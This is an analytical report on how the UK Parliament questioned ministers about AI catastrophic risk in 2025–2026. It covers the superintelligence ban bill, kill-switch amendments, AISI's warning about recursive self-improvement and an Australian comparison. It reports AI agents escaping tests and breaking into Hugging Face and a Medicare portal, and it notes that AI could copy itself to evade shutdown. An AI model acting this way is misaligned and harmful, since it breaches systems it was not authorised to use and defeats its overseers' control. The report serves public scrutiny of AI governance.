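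In the Commons on 25 June 2025, an MP asked when the government planned to bring forward proposals. Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, replied that he would introduce them "as soon as we have legislative proposals on AI". Bryant gave no date, but the MP used the follow-up question to ask about copyright. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then asked about an international AI safety agency based in Britain, which Bryant said the government was considering. According to Westminster Brief's record of the exchange, nobody mentioned Kyle's deadline, which was then about five months away.

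By autumn, ministers were emphasising existing law. When a peer asked which powers over superintelligence they were considering for AI legislation, Baroness Lloyd answered on 12 November that AI "is already regulated in the UK" (Parallel Parliament). Kyle's one-year timetable ended that month without a bill. The following spring, Lord Holmes wrote that a consultation signalled late in 2025 hadn't appeared either.

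The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. Lord Holmes obtained a question for short debate on 4 June about the case for one, and several peers asked what had happened to the promised bill. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped it for "a weaker approach". Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, also Labour, asked when the consultation would start, whether ministers would consider regulating development as well as use, and whether they would make testing compulsory for high-risk AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

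Watson said that the 2024 King's Speech had committed the government to binding regulation. That wording came from the manifesto, and a minister could have pointed out that the speech had promised less. No minister withdrew the promise in any of these exchanges. The government dropped the deadline in 2025 and left the promise out of its programme in 2026, so members had no single announcement to vote on or protest against.

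### How members legislate without the government

Any MP or peer can introduce a private member's bill, but getting enough time to pass it is much harder. In the Commons, MPs drawn in a ballot at the start of the session get priority on the Fridays set aside for these bills. Others can use the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP a short speech at a busy time of day but leaves the bill behind the ballot bills. The Lords has its own ballot. Lord Tarassenko entered it in 2026 with a bill to make AISI an independent statutory body, but wasn't drawn.

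Most bills lower in the queue never get a debate. When time runs out on a Friday, a clerk reads out the titles of those still waiting, and any MP can stop one by shouting "Object", without giving a reason. A 2025 transcript on Westminster Brief shows this happening to bills on the Bank of England's inflation targets, the rule of law and proportional representation. The bill's sponsor then names another Friday, but if the session ends first, the bill lapses.

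Lord Holmes introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 4 March 2025, but it lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026. Its first reading, a formality without debate, is the only stage listed on UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025). Its main provisions included an independent AI regulator. Holmes was mostly concerned with everyday harms, such as software that rejects job applicants without their knowledge, so the bill might have done little about loss of control even if it had passed.

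### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule to introduce a bill aimed specifically at catastrophic risk. He told MPs that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). ControlAI had drafted the bill with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*), and released the text the day before Sobel's speech (MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026).

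ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

This definition avoids two problems that had come up in the Lords. A court applying it wouldn't need to compare a machine's intelligence with a person's, so it wouldn't matter that experts disagree about what superintelligence is, as ministers often said. The bill also wouldn't cover AlphaFold, because a program that predicts protein shapes can't subvert the police. Lord Tarassenko had warned that a ban on "superhuman" AI could cover it.

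One problem with the definition is that it doesn't require general intelligence, so a swarm of adaptable military drones might meet it. Another is that it depends on a capability nobody could safely test. By the time a court had good evidence that a system could defeat the armed forces, a prosecution would be too late.

The bill therefore also regulates "precursors", the things a developer would need, or would probably produce, on the way to superintelligence. It has three kinds, with different rules for each:

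- **Resources** are measurable inputs, and ministers would have to include computing power. Suppliers chosen by the government would keep a register of their customers and report who was using large shares of their capacity.
- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close. The bill names hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. They count only if the AI can use them without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, for example by filtering training data.
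- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. Ministers would have to list automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train other AI systems with little human approval. Pursuing it intentionally would be a crime.

Developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, could bring life imprisonment, as could work on an accelerant. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

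These rules would affect work already under way. The main offence covers activities designed to materially improve one of the listed skills, and good intentions are no defence. A security company that trained an AI to break into networks autonomously, so that customers could fix the weaknesses it found, might be committing a crime with a maximum sentence of life. A narrower bill could exempt defensive work under licence. ControlAI would presumably answer that an AI trained to attack networks for a good reason can still make harmful attacks, and the escapes of July 2026 did happen during tests of hacking ability.

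The bill creates no offence for work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, and Kanishka Narayan had told MPs that none of the three leading companies trained its models in Britain. But it applies where a substantial part of the technical or organisational work takes place in the country, so researchers in London who designed a model for training in America might still be covered. ControlAI calls domestic prohibition a first step towards an international agreement. The bill would require the home secretary to seek such an agreement and to convene a meeting of ministers from different countries in each half of the year.

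Some of the least dramatic clauses might be the most useful to members frustrated by ministers' answers. Within six months of the Act, the home secretary would have to prepare plans for the emergence of a superintelligent system anywhere in the world, and test them in exercises twice a year. Parliament would get a summary, and its Intelligence and Security Committee would see the full plans. The first annual report would have to state the government's negotiating objectives. MPs had asked about preparation and international talks for months without getting this much information.

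Parliament would have less control over the detail, because ministers would write most of the rules in regulations that take effect unless either House rejects them. Adding new skills or accelerants would still need a vote in favour. The published text also contains mistakes. For instance, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the required precautions wrongly refers to the subsection on reviewing the government's risk assessment. A committee of MPs could quickly correct this, but the bill may not reach that stage.

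The government had rejected the bill before Sobel spoke. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government said a ban wasn't the "right approach" but left room for narrower measures on national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue a treaty. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

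The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than ControlAI's earlier statement, which had 125 supporters in May but called only for binding regulation. Some supporters may have missed the letter, but the difference in numbers suggests that many wanted regulation but not a ban. An American bill introduced later that month would also ban superintelligence, which it defines partly by the ability to destroy or disempower humanity (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

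The Commons listed Sobel's bill for second reading, the first debate on its principles, on Friday 13 November. Searches in early December found no report of a debate or vote that day. Without government support it had little chance of going further, and most likely an MP objected, as usual, or the House ran out of time before reaching it. Mondaq had expected it to get little further, but called it arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in Britain to date.

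### Adding AI to a cyber security bill

An amendment to a government bill has a great advantage over a private member's bill because ministers want the government's bill to pass and will find time for it. The amendment has to fit the bill's subject. Peers can usually get an amendment debated, and they can sometimes win a vote on it because the government has no majority in the Lords. If the Commons then rejects the change, the two Houses send the bill back and forth until they agree, as they did at length in 2025 over AI and copyright in the Data (Use and Access) Bill.

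The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill attracted most of the amendments on advanced AI. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. In May 2026 the government carried it over into the new session so that it wouldn't lapse when the old one ended (Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026*, 2026).

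| Who proposed it | What it would do | Government position |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Sobel, in the Commons | Let a minister shut down data centres in an AI emergency | Not part of the government's plans |
| Lord Clement-Jones, in the Lords | Let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems as a last resort | Rejected in September 2026 |
| Lord Tarassenko, in the Lords | Give AISI statutory powers | No reply found |
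| Lord Birt, in the Lords | Create a single Office for Cyber Resilience | Rejected the idea of a single regulator |
| The government, 19 October 2026 | Help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats | Its own amendment |

Sobel's version came first and had the support of more than ten MPs from several parties. It defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. This definition is harder to apply than the one in his later bill, because a court would have to decide what counts as upending international stability. In July Sobel described the threat as "an early warning shot" and argued that his proposal would force the government to face it.

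Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords in September. He called the power a "vital safety net" that would let the state halt a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure (ITPro, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). He stressed that ministers would use it only as a last resort (TechRadar, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). Under the peers' proposals, a minister could order systems to be shut down or premises closed if an AI system or data centre posed a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life (Mondaq, 2026).

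Explaining the government's reasons, a spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies were responsible for making their products safe, and that the cyber bill would already strengthen the country's defences. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) also reports that officials said the government was exploring whether the most serious risks needed "targeted interventions".

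The first reason is a good argument against relying on a shutdown power, since an order to a British data centre would be useless if hostile agents were attacking British hospitals from computers in another country. But it is a weak argument against having the power, because a rogue system might be running in Britain or depend on computers there, and switching those off could save lives even if the model survived abroad. The statement is a reply to a proposal to keep AI out of Britain, whereas Clement-Jones was asking for a way to deal with an emergency.

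A stronger objection is that a data centre may store a hospital's records alongside the system ministers want to stop, so shutting down the centre could cause some of the harm they were trying to prevent. A capable AI might also copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed, as Michael Cohen warned MPs in 2023. The power could still be useful despite these problems, but they suggest that ministers would need a detailed plan for using it. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power but told ITPro that it solved only half the problem, because Britain depends so heavily on foreign technology that overseas companies and governments could switch off British services themselves.

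Lord Tarassenko's three amendments were about AISI. His reasoning, which he had set out in June when describing his unsuccessful bill, was that a future government with a different view of AI could repurpose or close the institute overnight because no Act protects it. Lord Birt's proposal was broader. He thought a bill covering 12 infrastructure sectors left out too much of the economy, and he wanted one regulator that could recommend adding sectors as threats changed (Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*). Lord Holmes, who had proposed a single AI regulator in his own bill, supported him and tabled 48 amendments of his own.

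Ministers did respond to the subject, though not to these proposals. The government's amendment of 19 October is about understanding cyber incidents that involve AI, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Written evidence on the bill, published by UK Parliament, had identified a related weakness. Organisations would report a serious incident by the scale of the disruption, without recording whether AI was involved, so a new type of failure could be mistaken for an ordinary fault and happen again. The evidence proposed marking reports of incidents that involve AI and passing them to AISI, which could look for patterns and warn other sectors.

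The government's amendment may do something similar. It would help the country learn from AI incidents, but the published description includes no power to halt one and no requirement for a developer to report an agent that escaped without breaching an organisation covered by the bill.

Searches found no report of a vote on any of the amendments from backbenchers and peers. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham promised on 30 November to pass the bill, which was still before parliament, and to add an amendment committing the government to review whether the rules should cover its own services. Peers could still put their proposals to a vote at a later stage, but the government could ask the Commons to reverse any defeat.

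### The chatbot powers that did pass

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 is the clearest example of new AI powers becoming law. In February, Narayan had cited chatbots outside the Online Safety Act as an example of a gap in the law. Less than three months later, on 20 May, he told MPs that the new Act allowed ministers to bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content (Westminster Brief).

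Ministers have yet to use the power the Act gives them, and using it would have little effect on catastrophic risk. Rules on illegal content deal with what a chatbot says or shows to a user. They could help slightly if a chatbot gave a terrorist instructions for a weapon, since material that helps terrorists can be illegal. They don't cover how a company trains a model, how it contains one during a test, or whether it should release one. They would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that escaped and attacked Hugging Face, because those agents were not producing illegal content for a user.

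The Act does show that ministers were willing to legislate on AI when the conditions suited them. The harm was already happening and had identifiable victims, a regulator for online services already existed, and ministers could add the powers to a crime bill that was passing through parliament. A law on frontier models would have had to deal with foreign companies and a harm that hadn't yet happened, and no regulator for those models exists. Peers also tried to use a government bill to legislate on frontier models, but ministers controlled the majority needed to keep an amendment in it.

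### The case for waiting, and the reply

Donelan argued in 2023 that testing could start sooner than a law could pass. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the European Union's AI Office would not be fully working for two or three years, while Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) could already evaluate models. She was right that a government can set up a team of scientists faster than a legal regime, and AISI has since become the part of British AI policy that critics of that policy most want to protect.

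Her argument about pace has held up less well. If a new generation of models arrives every six months and an Act takes a year, the models will always be ahead of the law. Waiting doesn't fix this, because the next generation will be just as close when the wait is over. In the nearly three years since she spoke, parliament could have passed a law and amended it. Tarassenko proposes that AISI give expert advice and that ministers update the law through "Henry VIII powers", which let them change an Act without passing another one. This would be faster, but it would give parliament less say over the rules, and ministers have given few explanations so far.

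There are also economic arguments for waiting. In the June debate Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, said that regulation would protect the dominant firms, because large companies can afford compliance departments and start-ups can't. He also thought that Anthropic's decision to submit its Mythos model to AISI showed that companies have a commercial reason to take safety seriously. His first point is a good reason to confine any law to the few developers of the most powerful models, as Labour had promised. His second looked weaker by September, when AISI told MPs that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to a later version of Mythos.

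Lord Watson, who supports ControlAI's campaign, drew the opposite conclusion from Mythos. He told peers that Anthropic had chosen not to release the model to the public because of what it could do, but that a company more interested in profit might choose differently.

Lord Harper, another Conservative, opposed a single regulator but said he would support "a relatively short piece of legislation" giving existing regulators a duty to adopt a set of principles. Clark had asked Donelan for almost the same bill in 2023, when she and Harper were both in government.

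Lord Holmes rejects the idea that lawmakers must choose between regulation and innovation. He points to the financial regulator's "sandbox", which lets companies try out new products under supervision and which nearly a hundred jurisdictions have copied. He also cites polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of respondents supported an independent AI regulator. But people may want a regulator because of deepfakes or unfair hiring software, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for a law on superintelligence. The chatbot powers fit a warning from the institute's director, Gaia Marcus, that "wait-and-see" turns into "whack-a-mole", with ministers passing a separate rule for each harm after it appears (Computer Weekly).

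Baroness Harding criticised the delay, saying that doing nothing was "really dangerous", but she wanted the commission she had suggested in January, followed by detailed government proposals, rather than a hurried law. She feared that AI would follow the same course as social media, where years of inaction had ended in calls for a ban (Parallel Parliament). Her plan would take time, but it would probably have produced its proposals already if the government had begun in 2023.

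Ministers may have delayed legislation because they hadn't agreed on what to do, as well as to gather evidence, which is the usual defence of the delay. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 8 October 2026) reported that the government was struggling to decide how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

The American objection that worried Onwurah in 2025 was less certain by the following summer. Two days before the June debate, Donald Trump had set up a federal process for reviewing powerful new models before release. Baroness Alexander said it compelled companies to submit their models, while Lord Taylor of Warwick took it to be voluntary and wanted Britain to go further with a mandatory version. Either way, British ministers could no longer assume that Washington would object to any government check before release.

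Mondaq doesn't expect another King's Speech before late 2027. The government could introduce an AI bill sooner, since it doesn't have to announce one in a King's Speech first. The only bill in 10 Downing Street's account of what Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November is the cyber security bill.

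## Did parliament or outside events change the British government's position in 2026?

In January 2026 Baroness Lloyd told peers that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", where AI could improve itself without human direction. The government had become far more worried in ten months and now wanted an international agreement, but it still relied on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily.

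### January and November side by side

| Subject | Ministers in January 2026 | Burnham on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How near the danger is | Superintelligence may not be achievable, though some experts expect general AI by 2030 | AI that improves itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months" |
| Human control | AI must stay "secure and controllable" | "Humans must always retain control over AI systems" |
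| International agreement | Britain works with the UN and other partners; no view on a treaty | Britain will seek an agreement at the G20 |
| AI companies | Voluntary work with AISI is the best way to proceed | Companies should be transparent, and AISI can help to evaluate their models |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the change. The January speakers were junior ministers answering questions, while Burnham was there to make announcements. Ministers had also already acknowledged the risk. In a 2025 letter about AISI, the then science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that danger might come not only from people misusing AI models but "from the models themselves". The change in November was that a prime minister called the problem urgent and promised to devote Britain's G20 presidency to it.

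Burnham also used "tipping point" in two senses. In the account from 10 Downing Street, it is a possible technical event, the moment when AI can improve itself in ways people can't fully understand. But he also made a general judgement about the present, telling MPs that AI was already at the point where it "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

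### From Hugging Face to Narayan's speech

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Burnham became prime minister that month and abolished the science department on his first day, so for a while the reorganisation got more attention than the incident. Saran reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) that by 22 July an urgent question about the abolition had put the new government under pressure to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science.

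Kanishka Narayan gave MPs the government's account of the incidents in a written statement on 7 September, three days after Dame Chi Onwurah had written to ask him for one. He said that all the incidents had happened in testing or development, and that in some of them developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards or set tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. He wrote that existing good practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He also listed work already under way, including £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

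But he added that if AI capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling them, this could seriously threaten public safety and national security. Twelve weeks later AISI told Burnham that this could happen "on the current course".

Two days after the statement, Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, used Prime Minister's Questions to ask Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and said it could also help keep the country safer. In the remarks quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, he didn't say how Britain would get access to the model. He pointed instead to Narayan's seat in Cabinet, which he said had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government, and invited members of all parties to join in.

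Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. In response, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, then wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to call for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence.

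Narayan sounded much more worried in his speech of 12 October. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that he said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that AI would breach Britain's cyber defences, and that he spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence". He told companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks.

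Narayan could also report that AISI was again testing the latest American models, including Google's Gemini, after the White House reversed a ban on British access. LBC credits his lobbying for this success. But the episode weakened his claim to MPs in July that the companies cooperated because AISI was good at its job, since AISI had been just as good at it while the ban was in force.

ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the lack of any new regulatory power, as well as the missing timetable. She said ministers were only considering a requirement to report incidents, and that it might apply to the "victims" (the operators of essential services) rather than to AI companies. The government's amendment to its cyber security bill, tabled a week later, addressed the criticism that ministers would only "explore"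 changes, but not her point about AI companies.

### What AISI told the prime minister

At the Liaison Committee on 30 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Burnham about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham answered that he wanted people to treat the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". He said he had received a letter from AISI the day before and would publish it that afternoon, and he began to read from it. Byrne posted a transcript that evening (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

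AISI's director, de Zoete, and its director of research, Burnikell, signed the four-page letter. They began by noting that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. If AI came to do all of that work, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a more capable one with no human involvement. They wrote that it was highly uncertain whether development would go that far.

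In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence suggests they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read that caveat out to MPs.

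AISI's own tests explain some of the concern about speed. By February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete unaided was doubling in under five months, down from eight, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These tests measure hacking, though, and a model that hacks well may not be able to design its own successor.

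The most awkward passage for ministers was De Zoete and Burnikell's warning that clear signs of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", which Self reports in *Burnham* (2026). Ministers had been promising for a year to legislate "where needed". In December 2025 Narayan had praised AISI for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of policy, in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If AISI is right, a government that waits for clear evidence of need could start legislating too late for a law to help.

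### Which promises can members check?

Burnham announced a good deal, both to MPs and in the press release his office issued that afternoon.

| Announcement | Deadline | Can members check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister | None | Only that it exists, because Cabinet committees meet in private |
| Four "guardrails" for AI | None | No. They are principles for other countries to accept |
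| AISI will publish details of new international standards | Before the G20 meeting in Miami | Yes |
| A "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | G20 summit, 27–28 November 2027 | The result, yes, but Britain has promised only to seek it |
| An amendment committing the government to review whether the cyber bill should cover its own services | None | Yes, once ministers table it. The review could still decide against |
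| A National Cyber Action Plan | 9 December 2026 | Yes |
| £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences | None | In part. The announcement doesn't say how much goes to testing AI |
| Reviews of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and of all departments' defences | None | Hardly. Nobody promised to publish them |

The promise about AISI's standards is the best checkable commitment on catastrophic risk that British ministers made all year, because it specifies a body, an action and an event. Downing Street gave no date for the Miami summit, but the United States had announced in 2025 that it would take place on 14 and 15 December 2026. But AISI could satisfy the promise with a short outline, since it has to publish only "details", and only "for discussion". The plan due on 9 December has a firmer date but covers only cyber security, which is one part of the problem.

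The guardrails are vaguer. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is that governments and the public learn about the risks, and that developers report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the fourth is that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". Few people would dispute these aims, but they are harder to put into practice. Burnham's office did not say how quickly a company must report an incident or what would happen to one that refused an independent check.

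The compact also has a political problem, because the G20 works by consensus and Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. Burnham would need to change Trump's mind or accept a text weak enough for Trump to sign. Burnham also acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times. Yet he set no international deadline before the summit, except for AISI's standards.

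10 Downing Street did not mention an AI bill, legal powers for AISI, or any power to stop a dangerous model. Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain shouldn't need companies' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The government's position on this had barely changed since January, when Baroness Lloyd defended voluntary testing, even though two committees had since called for a bill.

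### What explains the change?

Too much happened at once for timing alone to show which of the six explanations is right, but it does narrow the choice. In February Narayan, the AI minister, was pleased that the world was talking less about long-term risk. On 8 July he told the business committee that the risks from advanced AI were "the single most important set of risks for our country". His view had therefore changed before the attack on Hugging Face, before Burnham took office, and months before the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

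Narayan gave the summer's AI incidents as a reason for his September statement, and in October he cited an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government website. This is good evidence that incidents kept ministers' attention on AI. But two days after the September statement, Burnham was still balancing risks against benefits at Prime Minister's Questions, so the incidents alone can't explain why he sounded so different in November. We also can't tell how much they changed ministers' minds and how much they gave Narayan, who was already worried, evidence to show his colleagues.

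Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, moved AISI and the AI minister closer to the centre of government in his July reorganisation. He doesn't seem to have taken office with strong views on AI. LBC reports that he told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the Financial Times's view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" for him in July. The change of prime minister probably mattered because it gave Narayan, the AI minister, better access to colleagues. Burnham said Narayan had greatly improved their understanding. It is impossible to know what Burnham's predecessor would have done by November.

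Burnham spent more time at the hearing on **AISI's advice** than on any other source. AISI's findings also fit the early change in Narayan's tone, because in May it had published tests in which most recent models exceeded an already steep trend. The letter itself is weaker evidence that AISI changed the government's position. It is dated Sunday 29 November, and by Monday afternoon Burnham had a Cabinet committee, four guardrails and a name for the compact, so he must have started on at least some of this before he received it. A Foreign Office minister had also told an MP on 27 November that AI would be at the heart of the G20 presidency.

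AISI may have briefed Burnham privately weeks earlier and then written up its advice in a form he could read out. Its staff work in a government department, and Burnham asked them to publish the letter, so we can't treat the letter as a warning forced on a reluctant prime minister. But AISI also depends on the companies' cooperation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. Its directors had reasons to be tactful, so their bluntness carries some weight.

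**Warnings from developers.** Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. His office said he had pressed both on how worried they were, but it didn't publish their replies. Some of the companies had already been publicly asking for rules. In October OpenAI told Byrne's committee that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that industry alone should not govern the technology. On the day of the hearing Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV.

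These warnings are credible because the companies know their own unreleased models. They may also serve the companies' interests, since rules that bind everyone can protect a market leader from rivals. The warnings seem to have had limited influence in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic had said that governments should set rules, and Burnham responded by asking for openness.

**The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions** forced services offline in the week before the hearing, and Burnham said its "speed and nature" indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that investigators had not established who was responsible. Burnham cited the attack as a reason for the reviews of government defences, and it probably also explains the amendment about the government's own services. It is a poor explanation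 for the rest, because using AI to attack a ministry is misuse, while the concern about recursive self-improvement is whether anybody remains in control.

Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and some of the rise could come from organisations getting better at spotting AI. Ministers had known about the threat since at least the spring, when Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned businesses in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do hacking work that had once needed rare expertise. The attack brought that threat to the government's own services. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, thought it took both the attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

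Parliament put pressure on the government over AI in the autumn. Davey made Burnham talk about AI in September. Narayan gave his October speech the day before the leading AI companies faced Byrne's business committee, and he may have wanted something to announce before that hearing. The committee reported on 18 November and urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek common rules. Burnham then made his announcements in answer to a question from Byrne, who wrote that evening that his committee's report had set out "many of the principles the PM picked up today".

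Byrne has a case, because two of the guardrails, on reporting incidents and on independent checks, closely match what his committee recommended. But others had proposed similar things. IBTimes UK notes that Amodei had called for testing, auditing and independent evaluators in an essay that same month. Burnham spoke to him two days before the hearing. Downing Street credited AISI and the heads of AI companies for Burnham's assessment and did not mention the committee, but governments seldom thank their critics, so the omission doesn't rule out influence. The clearest evidence against a large effect is that Burnham offered neither of the committee's central domestic demands, a regulator and a power to stop dangerous models.

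The most likely account is that AISI's findings convinced Narayan first, and that the summer's incidents and his new seat in Cabinet helped him convince others. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions then made AI an immediate concern for Burnham. Parliament played a smaller part. It gave Burnham a fixed date to answer questions, and probably some of the content of his guardrails. He could have announced a compact at a press conference instead, but then nobody would have been entitled to question him about it. Almost all the evidence is what ministers chose to say in public, so confidential advice or minutes could still overturn this account.

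### Since the hearing

Burnham wrote to the Liaison Committee about AI, and his office published the letter a few hours after the hearing (*PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, 2026). Searches in early December found no other formal step in parliament about the announcements, such as a debate, ministerial statement or committee report.

In the following days, a Times Radio presenter told Narayan that an AI expert lay awake over the possibility of human extinction, and asked whether he agreed. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he said, according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*. In January, Lord Leong had declined to recognise that risk when Lord Fairfax asked him to. Narayan then argued that Britain would be safe in the long term only if it built AI at home, which is close to what Baroness Lloyd had told Lord Hunt. He also advised people that week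 to open a second bank account in case of a cyberattack, according to The Week.

King Charles planned to host a session on principles for AI at the palace that Friday, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. Members of parliament will have their own opportunities soon afterwards, when the government's cyber plan is due on 9 December and AISI's standards are due before the Miami summit. The government must also reply to the business committee by 18 January 2027, and its reply will have to address the power to stop, which Burnham left out.

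## How do legislatures outside Britain question governments about AI risk?

OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October 2026, a week before the leading AI companies appeared before Liam Byrne's committee in London. The apology came after one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website in June. Ministers did not learn of the break-in until September. Five weeks after the hearing, the Australian government promised a regulator for frontier AI. British ministers had not made the same promise by the start of December.

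Some legislatures have tools that Westminster lacks or seldom uses. The Australian Senate often orders ministers to hand over documents, members of the European Parliament can ask about an AI law already in force, and India has committees that record ministers' promises. Members of the US Congress have no question time, so they often question AI companies.

### Australia's committee and the Medicare breach

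Well before the breach, an Australian Senate committee recommended dedicated legislation on high-risk uses of AI, explicitly including general-purpose models, in Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024). The Senate expects the government to respond to such reports within three months. The government took about sixteen months, responding on 1 April 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026).

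The law firm Lander & Rogers describes how the Australian government moved from proposing mandatory guardrails in September 2024 to a light-touch approach by 2025, then back towards regulation in 2026. On 15 July the government set up an Office of AI to write new national standards into law. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page, these would cover energy and water for large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. The page's summary of the standards doesn't mention loss of control.

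The opposition then proposed a parliamentary committee on AI, and the government backed it, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Both houses appointed the committee on 20 August, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) records. OpenAI had known about the breach for at least eight days by then but told nobody in the Australian government for another three weeks.

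Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government later released.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then breaks into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia |
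| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |
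| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

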